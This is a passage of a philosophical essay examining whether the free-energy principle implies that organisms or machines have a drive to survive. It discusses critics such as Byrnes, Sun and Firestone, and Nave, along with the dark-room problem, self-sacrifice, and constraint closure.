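All of this assumes that the system itself has a model whose predictions it acts to fulfil. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues for treating the models in this literature as instruments that scientists use, rather than as something organisms use. On that view, "the animal expects to stay warm" is a remark about an equation that is useful for describing the animal, and a drive that existed only in the equation couldn't make the animal do anything.

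Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, argues that the free-energy principle is a bare mathematical structure, "an empty formalism", which describes nature only once a scientist adds an interpretation. Andrews doesn't mean this as a complaint, and uses a case from ecology to show that such mathematics can still be useful. In 1910 the chemist Alfred Lotka published equations for reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926 the mathematician Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied during the First World War, when fishing almost stopped. The equations imply nothing about fish until somebody decides that the variables stand for populations rather than concentrations. If the free-energy principle is similar, any drive to survive would have to come from the interpretation rather than the principle itself.

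Andrews also jokes that a system "prefers" its most probable states in the way that a cat likes a laptop or "a ball likes to roll downhill". The cat and the ball may have similar statistics, since each tends to end up in a particular place, but only the cat likes being there.

The critics disagree with one another. Andrews accuses van Es of conflating the models that scientists build with generative models in the statistical sense. The philosophers Colombo and Wright warned in 2018 against confusing scientific models with the things they describe. According to Andrews, though, they then assumed that the probabilities in the principle are more than a modeller's tools, which allowed them to criticise it as a theory about the world.

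Ramstead and colleagues reply that there is no confusion. The scientist's model describes a system whose internal states track its surroundings, so the principle describes a part of nature that itself "behaves as if it were a map". They count anything that estimates the statistics of something else as having beliefs in the relevant sense, and they suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief". This answers van Es, since an estimator exists whether or not a scientist describes it. But it makes the notion of a model so broad that most things have one, as they acknowledge. A thermometer, for example, is an estimator even though it has no preference about the temperature.

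### The charge of tautology

Ramstead and colleagues describe their mathematics as a formal version of the truism that systems, on average, do what they do on average. Some critics object to it for this reason. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that its supporters, including Friston, agree. Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the brain and AI safety, doesn't object to tautologies as such, since every proved theorem is one, but he asks whether this one is useful.

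Byrnes compares the free-energy principle with Noether's theorem, which shows that every symmetry in the laws of physics has a corresponding conservation law. Physicists who tried to avoid the theorem would keep accidentally re-proving it in their ordinary work. By contrast, Byrnes has yet to find a claim about how the brain works that is easier to discuss with the free-energy principle than without it.

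His main example is a thermostat and heater, which can be described as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. Suppose two thermostats control one heater, which switches on only when both call for heat. Anyone who thinks of them as ordinary switches can see that the room will settle near the lower of the two settings, while someone who thinks in terms of predictions first has to work out what the pair predicts. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a later preprint, is harsher, calling the principle "fundamentally unscientific" and active inference a repackaging of feedback control.

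Byrnes also gives a test for claims that the principle implies organisms do X. If we can think of a very simple system that maintains itself and doesn't do X, the claim is wrong. The claim that organisms want to persist fails this test, because the noisy spring and the thermometer each have a steady state and want nothing. One could avoid this result by restricting the principle to living things, but then the conclusion depends on whatever is special about living things, not on the principle. One could also define wanting as a tendency to return to a steady state, but then the spring has wants too.

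Defenders mostly answer that Byrnes expects the wrong thing from a principle. Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, argues that principles are tools for building theories, and that experiments test the theories. He cites an experiment in which researchers connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong and, guided by active inference, gave them structured feedback. Within five minutes of play, the researchers found signs of learning that control cultures didn't show. But Leventov concedes a great deal about drives when he writes that the principle "in itself, is not a theory of agency", and that he would rather treat active inference as a theory inspired by the principle than as one derived from it. Active inference then assumes the agent's goals and whatever gets it to act on them, and the principle doesn't have to explain either.

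In a comment on Byrnes's post, the neuroscientist Jeff Beck argues instead that supporters of the principle are trying to define what a thing or an agent is, and that a good definition has to be a tautology. Mathematicians once thought it obvious that any property defines a set, until Russell's paradox showed that this idea contradicts itself. Beck thinks that only a formal definition can show whether "belief" has a similar flaw. If a type of agent is defined by the statistics of its boundary, then an agent of that type is necessarily "not straying too far from its definition". This is a reasonable defence of the project, but it makes persistence a condition for counting as that type of agent, which doesn't imply that the agent wants to persist, just as a bachelor is unmarried by definition but may want to marry.

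Another commenter compared the free-energy principle to Hamiltonian mechanics, and Byrnes replied that nobody would accept "stars burn hydrogen" as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics. That theory applies to everything, but only some objects burn hydrogen. Similarly, wanting to live is not a consequence of the free-energy principle if some things that persist don't want to live.

In December 2024 Byrnes added that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. Someone with a terminal illness may expect to die within a year but want very much to live. Leventov holds that in active inference "Goals are just beliefs about the future". To describe the patient, the theory then needs one distribution for what the patient forecasts and another for what the patient acts to bring about. Active inference provides both, as predictions and prior preferences, but only the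 preferences express what the agent wants. The steady-state density in the derivation describes where systems of a kind are usually found, and treating it as a set of preferences takes an extra step.

### Grading goals by how far a system looks ahead

If the principle applies to both springs and people, something else has to distinguish them. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) propose the temporal depth of a system's generative model, meaning how far into the past and future it reaches. They build on the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a migrating bird acts purposefully because it carries a program, whereas a historical process such as evolution can't act purposefully. Beni and Friston replace the program with a model that covers the consequences of actions the system has not yet taken.

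They compare a cup of tea with the person drinking it. The tea cools towards room temperature, which could be called its goal, but its rate of cooling depends only on the current temperature difference between the tea and the room. The drinker adds cold milk because she expects the tea to scald her otherwise. She may also take a small sip first, weighing the risk of a burnt tongue against what she would learn. In the theory's terms, the tea at most minimises free energy in the moment, while the drinker also minimises expected free energy over her possible actions. Her model includes her own actions as causes of what she will feel.

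Evolution, like the tea, doesn't compare the results of alternatives. Natural selection produces organisms that look designed for the future, but it selects among the variants that exist now. Beni and Friston conclude that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot", although they allow that simpler processes are goal-directed in a more basic sense. They liken the basic sense to correcting a disturbance in the body after it happens, and having goals to acting early to prevent it.

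This proposal improves on the readings above because it allows that only some persisting things have drives. It also partly answers another of Byrnes's complaints, that the literature blurs the "predictions" of a thermostat with those of a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. On Beni and Friston's account, the supercomputer has no goals, even though it forecasts days ahead, because its model doesn't include actions of its own.

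One remaining problem is that a modeller can give a shallow system a deep model. An engineer could describe a thermostat as planning to keep the room at 20 °C all week, and the description would fit its behaviour as long as nothing unusual happened. Beni and Friston themselves write that sophisticated systems "look as if" they evaluate the consequences of different choices. Using depth as a criterion therefore requires evidence that the system itself compares possible futures.

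The other problem is that depth shows only that a system can have goals, not which goals it has. The tea drinker's goal is drinkable tea. A chess program may search twenty moves ahead, through positions that depend on its own moves, but none of those positions includes the computer it runs on. A drive to persist that can deal with new dangers may require looking ahead, but it also requires the system to represent its own continuation and favour it.

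### What a drive would change

If a drive to persist is more than a description, a system that has one should sometimes behave differently from a system that merely persists. The difference would show when staying in its typical states and surviving require different actions. Returning to a typical state after a disturbance isn't evidence of a drive, because a spring does that too.

Suppose the person from the earlier example, whose temperature usually stays within half a degree of 37 °C, is in a warm house while a flood rises outside. Wading out now would chill them to 35.5 °C for an hour, which adds 4.5 nats of surprisal. Staying would keep them at 37 °C for that hour, but then the water would drown them and cool the body to, say, 27 °C, which adds 200 nats. With one reading an hour, a system that compared the options only on the next reading would stay, while one that added up the surprisal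 of the next two readings would leave, because leaving adds 4.5 nats in total and staying adds 200.

A system that leaves before a danger has done any harm, and gives something up to do so, provides better evidence of a drive to persist than any amount of returning to normal. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because the system is protecting its temperature readings, and a corpse that someone kept at 37 °C would have equally good ones. But little besides a living person keeps temperature, heartbeat, breathing and blood sugar all normal, so with enough variables, a preference for usual readings becomes hard to distinguish in practice from a preference for staying alive.

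A delivery robot warned that a bridge is collapsing has a reason to avoid it whether it values its survival intrinsically or only as a means of delivering its parcels, so avoiding the bridge doesn't show which kind of self-preservation it has. If the robot also learns that an equally good replacement will deliver the parcels, only intrinsic self-preservation still gives it a reason to avoid the bridge.

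| Situation | Merely persists | Survival as a means | Survival as an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something pushes the system out of its usual states | Returns | Returns | Returns |
| The system learns of a danger that has not yet affected it | Carries on | Avoids the danger | Avoids the danger |
| It also learns that an equally good replacement would take over its work | Carries on | Stops avoiding the danger if that costs anything | Still avoids the danger |

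A robot might carry on towards the bridge because it doesn't understand the warning. To rule this out, one would check whether it acts on similar warnings about other things, such as whether it takes another route when it hears that a road has closed. If it responds to news about roads but ignores equally clear news about its own destruction, it probably lacks the drive to persist.

It matters that the test changes only what the system believes. The complete class theorem, a result in decision theory, implies that under fairly general conditions one can describe a system's behaviour as optimal given some combination of beliefs and costs. Someone who watches a single pattern of behaviour can therefore choose a combination that includes a survival drive or one that doesn't. That is much harder when they have to explain the same system's behaviour in all three rows of the table.

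The derivation from a steady state covers only the first row, where all three kinds of system do the same thing. Behaviour in the other two rows depends on what each system can foresee and what it favours. Nobody can explain to an animal that a replacement is available, but a parent whose death would help its offspring survive is in a similar position.

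## What about organisms that risk or end their own lives?

Healthy cells dismantle themselves on cue, some ants burst open to stop an enemy, and people go on hunger strike. If every living thing had a drive to survive, we would expect such exceptions only where something had gone wrong. An older puzzle concerns an imaginary animal that avoids surprise so well that it starves.

### The dark room

An empty, dark, silent room offers almost no surprises. If animals minimise surprise, it seems they should find such a room and stay there until they die. This is the dark-room problem. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses it as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

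Thornton poses a dilemma for the claim that animals minimise surprise. If surprise depends only on how often raw sensations occur, the best policy is to block out all sensation, which is absurd. If it depends instead on how the animal interprets its world, and any interpretation will do, then every behaviour minimises surprise under some interpretation and the claim is empty.

Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model, and most animals' models predict a varied world. Suppose an animal's model gives each hour a one-third chance of being dark and a two-thirds chance of being light. In a permanently dark room, its sensations never vary, but every hour has a surprisal of 1.1 nats. An ordinary day with eight dark hours averages 0.64 nats an hour, so the animal should leave the room.

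The same model would favour a permanently lit room even more, at 0.41 nats an hour. The animal will prefer ordinary days to both rooms only if it expects alternation between light and dark as well as a certain amount of each. Friston accepts this, and says the models must include wandering through different states, because evolution shaped them in a changing world. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* likewise says that agents expect to explore and would find it surprising if they didn't. Animals that evolved to live in caves have different expectations, so a dark room doesn't surprise them.

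More specific expectations keep most animals from starving. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and to dehydration as examples of innate priors that natural selection can supply. An animal that expects normal blood sugar finds starvation surprising, so it looks for food. This solves the dark-room problem, but only by putting the animal's survival needs into its expectations. In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, reaching minimum free energy means that an agent's beliefs fit its surroundings and, if the agent has preferences, that it also gets the sensations it prefers.

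Thornton illustrates the same dependence with four camera robots at a football match. All four minimise surprise and see the same pink blob, but they assign probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, one does nothing, one wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag, and one recognises a pink elephant and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that somebody first has to specify the robot's niche and the period over which to average.

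### Predicting hunger and wanting food

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that Friston's reply has a serious drawback. Their argument is against predictive processing, the theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. This theory is closely related to the free-energy principle. They first reject the obvious answer, that hunger would drive the animal out, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". In *Predictive Processing*, a short letter responding to them, Klein (2020) describes the theory's toolkit as having "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". The theory therefore has to explain why a hungry animal eats, when it could remove the error by predicting more hunger.

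One option is to make some predictions impossible to revise. "I won't die" is too vague to guide behaviour. "I drink when I'm thirsty" is specific enough, but people abandon it when the water is unsafe, during religious fasts and on hunger strike. Adding these exceptions to the prediction turns it into a description of what people do. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as either false or trivially true. They think "we leave dark rooms because we predict that we will" is also either false or trivially true.

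In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond that some predictions are usefully optimistic. The body keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. Such predictions have high innate precision, meaning that the system has great confidence in them, so a mismatch leads it to act rather than revise the prediction. But precision can shift, and they suggest that in a hunger striker or a martyr, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than signals from the body.

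They also deny that the theory is trivial, because once we specify an organism's body and niche, and with them its initial expectations "given their viability conditions", everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This does constrain behaviour, but it also confirms that the conditions for staying alive are specified before any minimising starts. And if convictions can outweigh hunger, the theory doesn't guarantee that the expectations that keep an organism alive will always determine what it does.

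Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reply by adding to the room a drip with the right electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. They call this the Homeostatic Room and doubt that anyone would stay in it. They also argue that "optimistic" predictions reintroduce desires under another name, since an ascetic's optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation and someone else's is a feast. Pessimistic predictions are a further difficulty, because people who expect to drink too much tonight may ask their friends to stop them, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction should make them drink more.

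I find the Homeostatic Room more informative about survival than the original version, because an agent that wanted only to survive would never leave it. A defender can say that people leave because they also expect friends and mountain walks, but then staying alive is only one expectation among many.

### Leaving comfort to avoid something worse

Another reply relies on foresight. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent minimising surprise over a long period should accept more surprise now to have less later. Exploring beyond the room raises prediction error for a while, but what the agent learns helps it predict better afterwards. Sun and Firestone ask whether the period is meant to be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and point to terminally ill people who finally take the trip they always wanted. These people have little time left to use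 what they learn.

Foresight also matters for regulating the body. In homeostasis, an organism keeps quantities such as temperature within limits. In allostasis, it acts in advance, as when an animal drinks before it is short of water. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, extend the free-energy account from homeostasis to allostasis and then to agents that can disengage from the present and consider what would happen if they acted differently. They reserve the word "cognition" for this last ability, which excludes bacteria that merely adjust to cues. An agent with this ability can leave a warm house before a flood arrives. Klein explains that correcting errors as they occur is often too slow for survival, because an answer that is right in the long run is no help when a lion is approaching.

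Some behaviour that looks self-destructive can help the individual survive. A trapped deer that chews off its leg is badly injured but may avoid death. Lemmings that rush off cliffs into the sea, despite their reputation for suicide, are emigrating from a crowded habitat that has run short of food. However, it doesn't follow that a deer compares possible futures.

An animal's foresight about its own future can't explain behavior that is certain to kill it, because the animal won't be alive to benefit.

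### Daredevils

Daredevils fall between the deer and cases of certain death. They take extreme risks without any apparent need. Hunger, predators, rivals and mating don't explain their behavior, most members of their species don't share it, and often they have never tried it before. Typical cases are people who copy dangerous stunts from social media, or a motorcyclist who comes across a canyon for the first time and decides to jump it. If the principle implies that every organism is hard-wired to preserve itself by avoiding surprise, daredevils are counterexamples.

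If the principle only describes where systems of a kind are usually found, a few reckless jumps don't contradict it, just as an occasional large kick doesn't contradict the statistics of a noisy spring. But then the principle doesn't explain why the rider jumps. To explain that, a defender has to turn to active inference and say what the rider expects.

Perhaps the rider greatly underestimates the danger. Someone who has only watched a stunt on a screen has seen the excitement and heard the laughter, but has never felt the fear or the pain. A rider who makes this mistake may value survival as much as anyone else.

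Curiosity is a weaker explanation for the rider's jump than it seems. Active inference agents seek information, and jumping is the most convincing way to answer the question "Can I make this jump?", but the answer to a yes-or-no question can reduce uncertainty by at most 0.7 nats. In the earlier example of the flood, one temperature reading from a drowned body had a surprisal 200 nats above normal. If a fatal fall adds the same surprisal, then a 1 in 100 chance of dying adds 2 nats on average, and the jump would have to answer about three evenly balanced questions to make up for it. At 1 in 10, it would have to answer nearly thirty. An agent with these expectations shouldn't jump out of curiosity unless it misjudges the odds.

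The last possibility is that the rider needs the thrill. Researchers have linked reduced functioning of the dopamine system to sensation-seeking, and people affected may find ordinary activities dull. As each thrill becomes familiar, they seek a stronger one, such as a steeper roller coaster. In the theory's terms, they expect a level of excitement that is characteristic of them, and they act to restore it even at the risk of their lives. All three explanations are still speculative, but this one shows most clearly how keeping to one's usual states could shorten one's life.

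### Dying for a body or a lineage

In programmed cell death, a cell uses its own machinery to take itself apart. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021), which treats evolution as a learning process without relying on the free-energy principle, describes this as lowering the organism's loss function while raising the cell's. It adds that altruistic suicide now appears to be universal in biology, although biologists once thought programmed cell death was limited to multicellular organisms. Evolution can also favour the altruistic death of whole organisms when selection on groups or kin is strong enough.

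The free-energy principle can describe both levels. *The Markov blankets of life* argues that blankets nest, so that many small systems with blankets can form a larger system with its own. In simulations, *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2019) found that such larger structures emerge when the small elements start with suitable prior beliefs, such as genetic ones. When a damaged cell destroys itself, it leaves its own characteristic states but helps the body stay within the body's, and so the body persists. But the principle applies equally to the cell and the body, and doesn't determine which should give way to the other.

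Among animals, the beneficiaries are usually relatives. Workers of some ant species rupture themselves in territorial fights, covering their rivals in a sticky irritant. Some male mantises and spiders mate even though the female may eat them. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* summarises the biologist W. D. Hamilton's standard explanation. Relatives are more likely than average to carry the same genes, so behaviour that reduces an animal's own reproduction can spread if it increases its relatives' reproduction enough. If a parent dies saving five offspring but would otherwise have had two more, its lineage is three offspring better off. Acts that reduce the animal's own reproduction by more than they increase that of all the recipients combined are harder to explain.

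Free-energy accounts of evolution can accommodate a parent that dies saving its young, although they weren't designed for this case. *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics* (2023) treats natural selection as Bayesian model selection. Each organism is in effect a model, its interactions with its environment provide evidence for or against it, and over generations selection favours the models with more evidence. *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* describes the organism as a kind of experiment that tests prior beliefs implicit in its genes. The experiment can end with the parent's death and still have supported those beliefs, since the lineage continues through the young it saved.

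The variational synthesis also holds that natural selection and individual action appear to optimise the same quantity, model evidence. That is possible only if model evidence doesn't measure how long the individual lives. In the 2012 conversation, Friston says that creatures that keep their sensory states orderly only briefly have lower adaptive fitness. But a male mantis that mates and is eaten can leave more descendants than one that lives longer without mating. To treat the mantis as minimising surprise, we have to assume that its expectation of mating is stronger than its expectation of staying whole. Natural selection could well have given it such expectations, but they would then serve its lineage at the expense of its life.

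### Suicide

Human suicide differs from these cases because it often benefits nobody, and explanations of it should be modest. Researchers who apply active inference to suicidal thinking have looked at one of the most robust risk factors, hopelessness, which is the belief that nothing one does can make things better. An agent that had learned this belief would no longer expect any plan to lead to the outcomes it prefers, and so would lose its usual reasons for acting. Other work emphasises that false beliefs can persist despite contrary evidence. On these accounts, the belief that persists is about oneself and one's prospects. It can be badly mistaken, and it can change with treatment or time.

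Hohwy writes that self-evidencing involves a modest optimism, a belief that the world allows the agent to keep existing. People who feel hopeless seem to have lost that belief, though they are still self-evidencing agents by his definition. If so, this optimism is common among such agents, but self-evidencing doesn't guarantee it.

Hunger strikes and martyrdom are harder to reconcile with a universal drive to survive than suicide, which these accounts treat as a disorder of learning. Van de Cruys and colleagues explain hunger strikes and martyrdom without any malfunction, using the same shifts in precision that they use to explain everyday goals. The striker or martyr maintains a self-model, as someone loyal to a cause, at the body's expense. *A matter of psychic life and death* even argues in the other direction, using the principle to reappraise the death drive of psychoanalysis. If the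 same mathematics can accommodate both a drive to live and a drive to die, we probably can't use it to tell which of them an organism has.

### Is self-evidencing selfish?

The martyr's case is also relevant to the moral worry that, if everything an agent does gathers evidence for its own model, helping others might seem to be disguised egotism. Hohwy denies that ethics can arise from self-evidencing alone, but he thinks the theory still leaves room for ethics, and he emphasises the role of democratic discourse.

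If, as Hohwy holds, no values follow from self-evidencing, then the value of one's own survival doesn't either, and the theory supports egoism no more than altruism. Hohwy also holds that people can shape themselves by acting in ways that provide evidence for a particular model of who they are. Someone who sees herself above all as a mother may run into a burning house for her child. She acts in keeping with one part of her model but risks destroying the whole model, and self-evidencing alone doesn't determine which she should protect.

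A body can outlast its cells, a lineage can outlast its members, and a cause can outlast the people who die for it. The free-energy principle can describe many such patterns for as long as they last, but it doesn't single out the individual organism as the one that has to survive. To get a drive for self-preservation, we have to add that the individual expects to stay alive and that this expectation outweighs its others. Natural selection has given most animals something close to this dominant expectation most of the time, because animals usually have to survive to reproduce.

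## Can a machine have a drive to survive, or only a living thing?

An engineer could give a delivery robot the strong expectation of staying alive that natural selection has given most animals. The robot would then avoid collapsing bridges much as an animal does. The philosopher Kathryn Nave would deny that this gives the robot its own drive to survive, because nothing about its existence depends on what it does. Her argument, which she made in a doctoral thesis and then a book, is also an argument against deriving such a drive from the free-energy principle.

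### Why stability isn't enough

The argument starts from the principle's account of survival, in which an organism survives for as long as a few quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, stay within limits. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, points out that the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby held almost the same view half a century earlier. Ashby took survival to mean nothing more than staying stable when disturbed. He therefore accepted that a pendulum that comes to rest hanging straight down has "selected" that position, and that an organism differs from a pendulum only in the complexity of its mechanisms.

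Nave's main example is meant to counter the reply that complexity, and especially foresight, is what matters. The control centre for Britain's electricity grid, outside Reading, monitors millions of sensors to keep the transmission lines at 400 kilovolts. When supply exceeds demand, it lowers prices. When demand rises, it draws on reserves such as the water stored above Dinorwig power station in Snowdonia. It also uses AI forecasts of demand and weather to act before a shortage develops. The centre depends on its own success, since its computers run on the electricity it regulates and its backup generators could power them for only a limited time in a blackout.

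But a blackout wouldn't damage the centre's silicon and copper. If engineers restored the power a month later, it could carry on as before. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane, however, are always breaking down, and the chemical activity that replaces them needs other enzymes and an intact membrane. A bacterium that goes without energy for too long loses the structure it would need to start again. A system is precarious in this sense if its parts fall apart unless its own activity keeps rebuilding them.

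In the podcast interview *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Nave uses a simpler example to show that a loop of activities isn't enough either. A robot seeks out sunlight to charge its solar panels, and the charge powers its search for sunlight. Each activity keeps the other going, but the robot's structure would still be there after a week in a cupboard.

Nave's positive proposal is constraint closure, which she takes from the theoretical biologists and philosophers Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint is a structure that channels a process that would happen anyway, so that the process has an effect it otherwise wouldn't. Gas expands whether or not it is in a cylinder, but in a cylinder it can drive a piston. Enzymes channel chemical reactions, and a cell's membranes keep a gradient from dissipating, so the cell can use it to produce its energy supply. A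 system has constraint closure when its constraints depend on one another to keep existing. An engine has constraints but not closure, because running the engine doesn't rebuild the cylinder.

A toy model shows the difference. Let $S$ be the amount of working structure in a cell, and let $E$ be 1 when energy is available and 0 when it isn't:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \underbrace{E\,\frac{2.5\,S^2}{1+S^2}}_{\text{rebuilding}} - \underbrace{S}_{\text{decay}}$$

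Rebuilding requires both energy and existing structure. While energy is available, a healthy cell settles at $S = 2$. If the energy stops, $S$ falls by half about every 0.7 units of time. If the energy returns within about 1.4 units, the cell recovers. After that, $S$ is below 0.5, where decay is faster than rebuilding, and the cell decays to nothing even with all the energy it can use. For the control centre, the corresponding equation over any ordinary blackout is $dS/dt = 0$, so the length of the outage makes no difference.

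Nave's thesis concludes that only systems with constraint closure "have their own existence as the goal of their operations". According to the publisher's summary, Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* argues that the free-energy principle can't explain where purposes come from in living things because it applies to any stable inanimate system. The summary adds that, as this became apparent, some of the principle's advocates began using it to explain purposes away. Nave instead thinks that the principle's failure to distinguish organisms from machines is a limitation of the principle, not evidence that they don't differ.

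### Organisms that change their own rules

Even the toy cell is too much like a machine for Nave, because its equation never changes. She argues that organisms replace their material and also change what they can do, in ways nobody could list in advance, so they have no fixed set of characteristic states to return to. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly leaves most of its usual states behind, and we count this as growing up rather than dying. In the interview, Nave recalls a passage in the free-energy literature that equates an organism's phase transitions with its death. She replies that a theory of life has to explain what persists through such a change, so that we can call it an adaptation.

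*What Drives the Brain?* (Chollat-Namy and Montévil, 2025) develops a related alternative to the free-energy principle, in which partial disorganisation allows a living system to reorganise itself in new ways. Nave's recent work also treats variability as useful. Populations can carry hidden differences that have no effect until conditions change. For example, when researchers put surface-dwelling fish into cave water, some turn out to carry variations that favour losing their eyes, although all would normally have developed eyes. Nave suggests that organisms should tolerate as much variation as they can survive, which is almost the opposite of keeping surprisal low.

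A defender of the principle can answer that characteristic states may be defined broadly enough to include both caterpillars and butterflies. This works for life cycles that have happened many times before, but less well for a new way of living, which has no previous cases from which to estimate a probability. The path-based version of the principle does not require a steady state, but it still assumes that the rules of motion stay the same during the interval it describes.

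Nave's position is less hostile to active inference than this might suggest. The podcast's host, Paul Middlebrooks, mentions readers who took the book as permission to stop worrying about the free-energy principle. Nave herself says she has no objection to much of the work done with active inference, and that living things have to keep some quantities stable in order to change at all. In her thesis, she accepts that predictive control helps organisms anticipate threats to their self-production, but she denies that an organism's goals come from this control.

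### How much does precariousness prove?

Some organisms can be switched off and restarted. Clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen, where metabolism effectively stops, and some have developed into healthy babies after decades in storage. A stored embryo looks more like the control centre than the starving bacterium. Nave could reply that the cold stops decay as well as activity, whereas the control centre needs no special protection. That seems right, but it makes precariousness depend on conditions. An inactive organism falls apart at the temperatures where it normally lives, but a computer would also fall apart if it were hot enough to melt silicon.

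A candle flame's heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and once the flame goes out, more wax and oxygen won't relight it. So a flame is precarious, but few people would credit it with a drive to survive. Moreno and Mossio exclude flames by requiring several distinct constraints that maintain one another.

| System | Returns to its usual state | Helps to keep up its own energy supply | Falls apart if its activity stops | Has many parts that rebuild one another |
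|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Yes | No | No | No |
| Electricity control centre | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sun-seeking robot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column separates bacteria from everything else in the table, but it's less clear that it identifies a drive. Nave accepts that a bacterium probably can't care whether it survives, but she claims that it has something it "could, at least in principle, learn to care about", while the control centre doesn't. Such a need is weaker than a drive that would lead a system to avoid a danger it had only heard about. A bacterium needs sugar much as a plant needs water, and neither has to represent its own death to have that need.

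Programmed cell death is a harder case for Nave's view. A cell that dismantles itself on cue has constraint closure until it starts, and it uses parts it built. If having constraint closure meant having one's own existence as a goal, the cell would be acting against its goal. Nave might answer that in an animal the relevant system is the whole body. In the interview, she describes cells in multicellular organisms as restraining one another, and cites research that treats cancer as a breakdown of this collective restraint. But she would then have to say which level has the goal, which is the same difficulty we saw with nested Markov blankets.

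### The pebble challenge

Defenders of the principle have long known that it covers too much. In 2007, Friston and Klaas Stephan asked how a plant differs from a stone, and answered that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings while a stone is largely at equilibrium. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) argues that this answer is insufficient because stones also absorb and release heat.

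They call the problem the pebble challenge. One can treat a pebble's surface molecules as its sensory states, the molecules next to them as its active states and the rest as its internal states. The pebble then has a Markov blanket, and one can describe it as minimising free energy and inferring the causes of what happens at its surface. If so, the description doesn't by itself distinguish living things from non-living ones.

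*The markov blankets of life*, a 2018 paper led by Kirchhoff, had already tried to address the problem by distinguishing two kinds of active inference. Its example of the simpler kind, "mere active inference", is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam, which fall into step because each moves the beam slightly. Someone who knows the state of one pendulum can infer the state of the other, so the paper describes the clocks as inferring each other. In "adaptive active inference", a system can also change how it interacts with its surroundings by comparing the expected free energy of different actions.

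The paper's example of adaptive active inference is an animal near a riverbank that can't swim. An animal with no expectations about water might go in to resolve its uncertainty about what would happen. If it drowned, then after a few generations of natural selection its relatives' descendants would inherit the expectation that creatures like them aren't found in water, and would keep away from the edge. Survival depends on having a model that predicts far enough ahead and contains the right prior beliefs.

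Like Beni and Friston's criterion of temporal depth, this excludes pebbles and clocks but would include chess programs and the electricity control centre. The 2018 paper also suggests that the ultimate aim of an adaptive system is to arrange a world so predictable that mere active inference is enough. Its example is the sea squirt, which swims as a larva, attaches to a suitable surface and then digests its own brain. On this view, looking ahead is useful only while the world remains unpredictable, so it would be an odd mark of a system that values itself.

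In the later paper, van Es and Kirchhoff concede that an autonomous system need not be able to modify its interactions. They define autonomy by operational closure and precariousness. A network of processes is operationally closed if each process enables, and is enabled by, at least one other, and it is precarious if the processes would stop without this support. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and this exchange supplies the metabolism. In their pebble example, a river moves the pebble and the surrounding stones wear it down, but this abrasion doesn't keep the river flowing, so the processes don't form a loop.

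Van Es and Kirchhoff also reject several easier answers. One calls a system autonomous if the environment doesn't act directly on its internal and active states, which is true of anything with a Markov blanket. Another uses "information length", roughly the variety of states a system passes through. A single pebble scores low, but a shingle beach with enough varied pebbles might score as high as a bacterium. This measure makes the difference between living and non-living things a matter of degree, and they want a difference in kind.

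Van Es and Kirchhoff suggest modelling an autonomous system as a closed network of smaller systems, each with a Markov blanket, that enable one another. Researchers could then use the free-energy principle to describe living things without treating pebbles as alive. But only the network's closure distinguishes the two, and van Es and Kirchhoff take that idea from outside the principle. Nave would add that closure among processes is still too weak a criterion, because the sun-seeking robot meets it.

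### Can the principle be combined with enactivism?

Operational closure comes from enactivism, the view in philosophy of mind that an organism's mental life grows out of the activity of maintaining itself. Three leading enactivists, Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer, doubt that the free-energy principle can borrow the idea. In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), they argue that attempts to combine the frameworks confuse a Markov blanket, a pattern of statistical independence, with the process by which a living system sets itself apart from its surroundings. A pebble has a Markov blanket but does not carry out this process.

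Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer's deeper objection is that an agent's dependence on its history is incompatible with a steady state whose probabilities don't change over time. In enactivism, an agent can alter the constraints on its interaction with the world, and this can change which variables matter and what laws govern them. What it becomes therefore depends on the path it has taken. If they are right, it is a mistake to call a living system's steady-state density its "preferences", because a creature that can acquire new needs has no single density to serve as its preferences.

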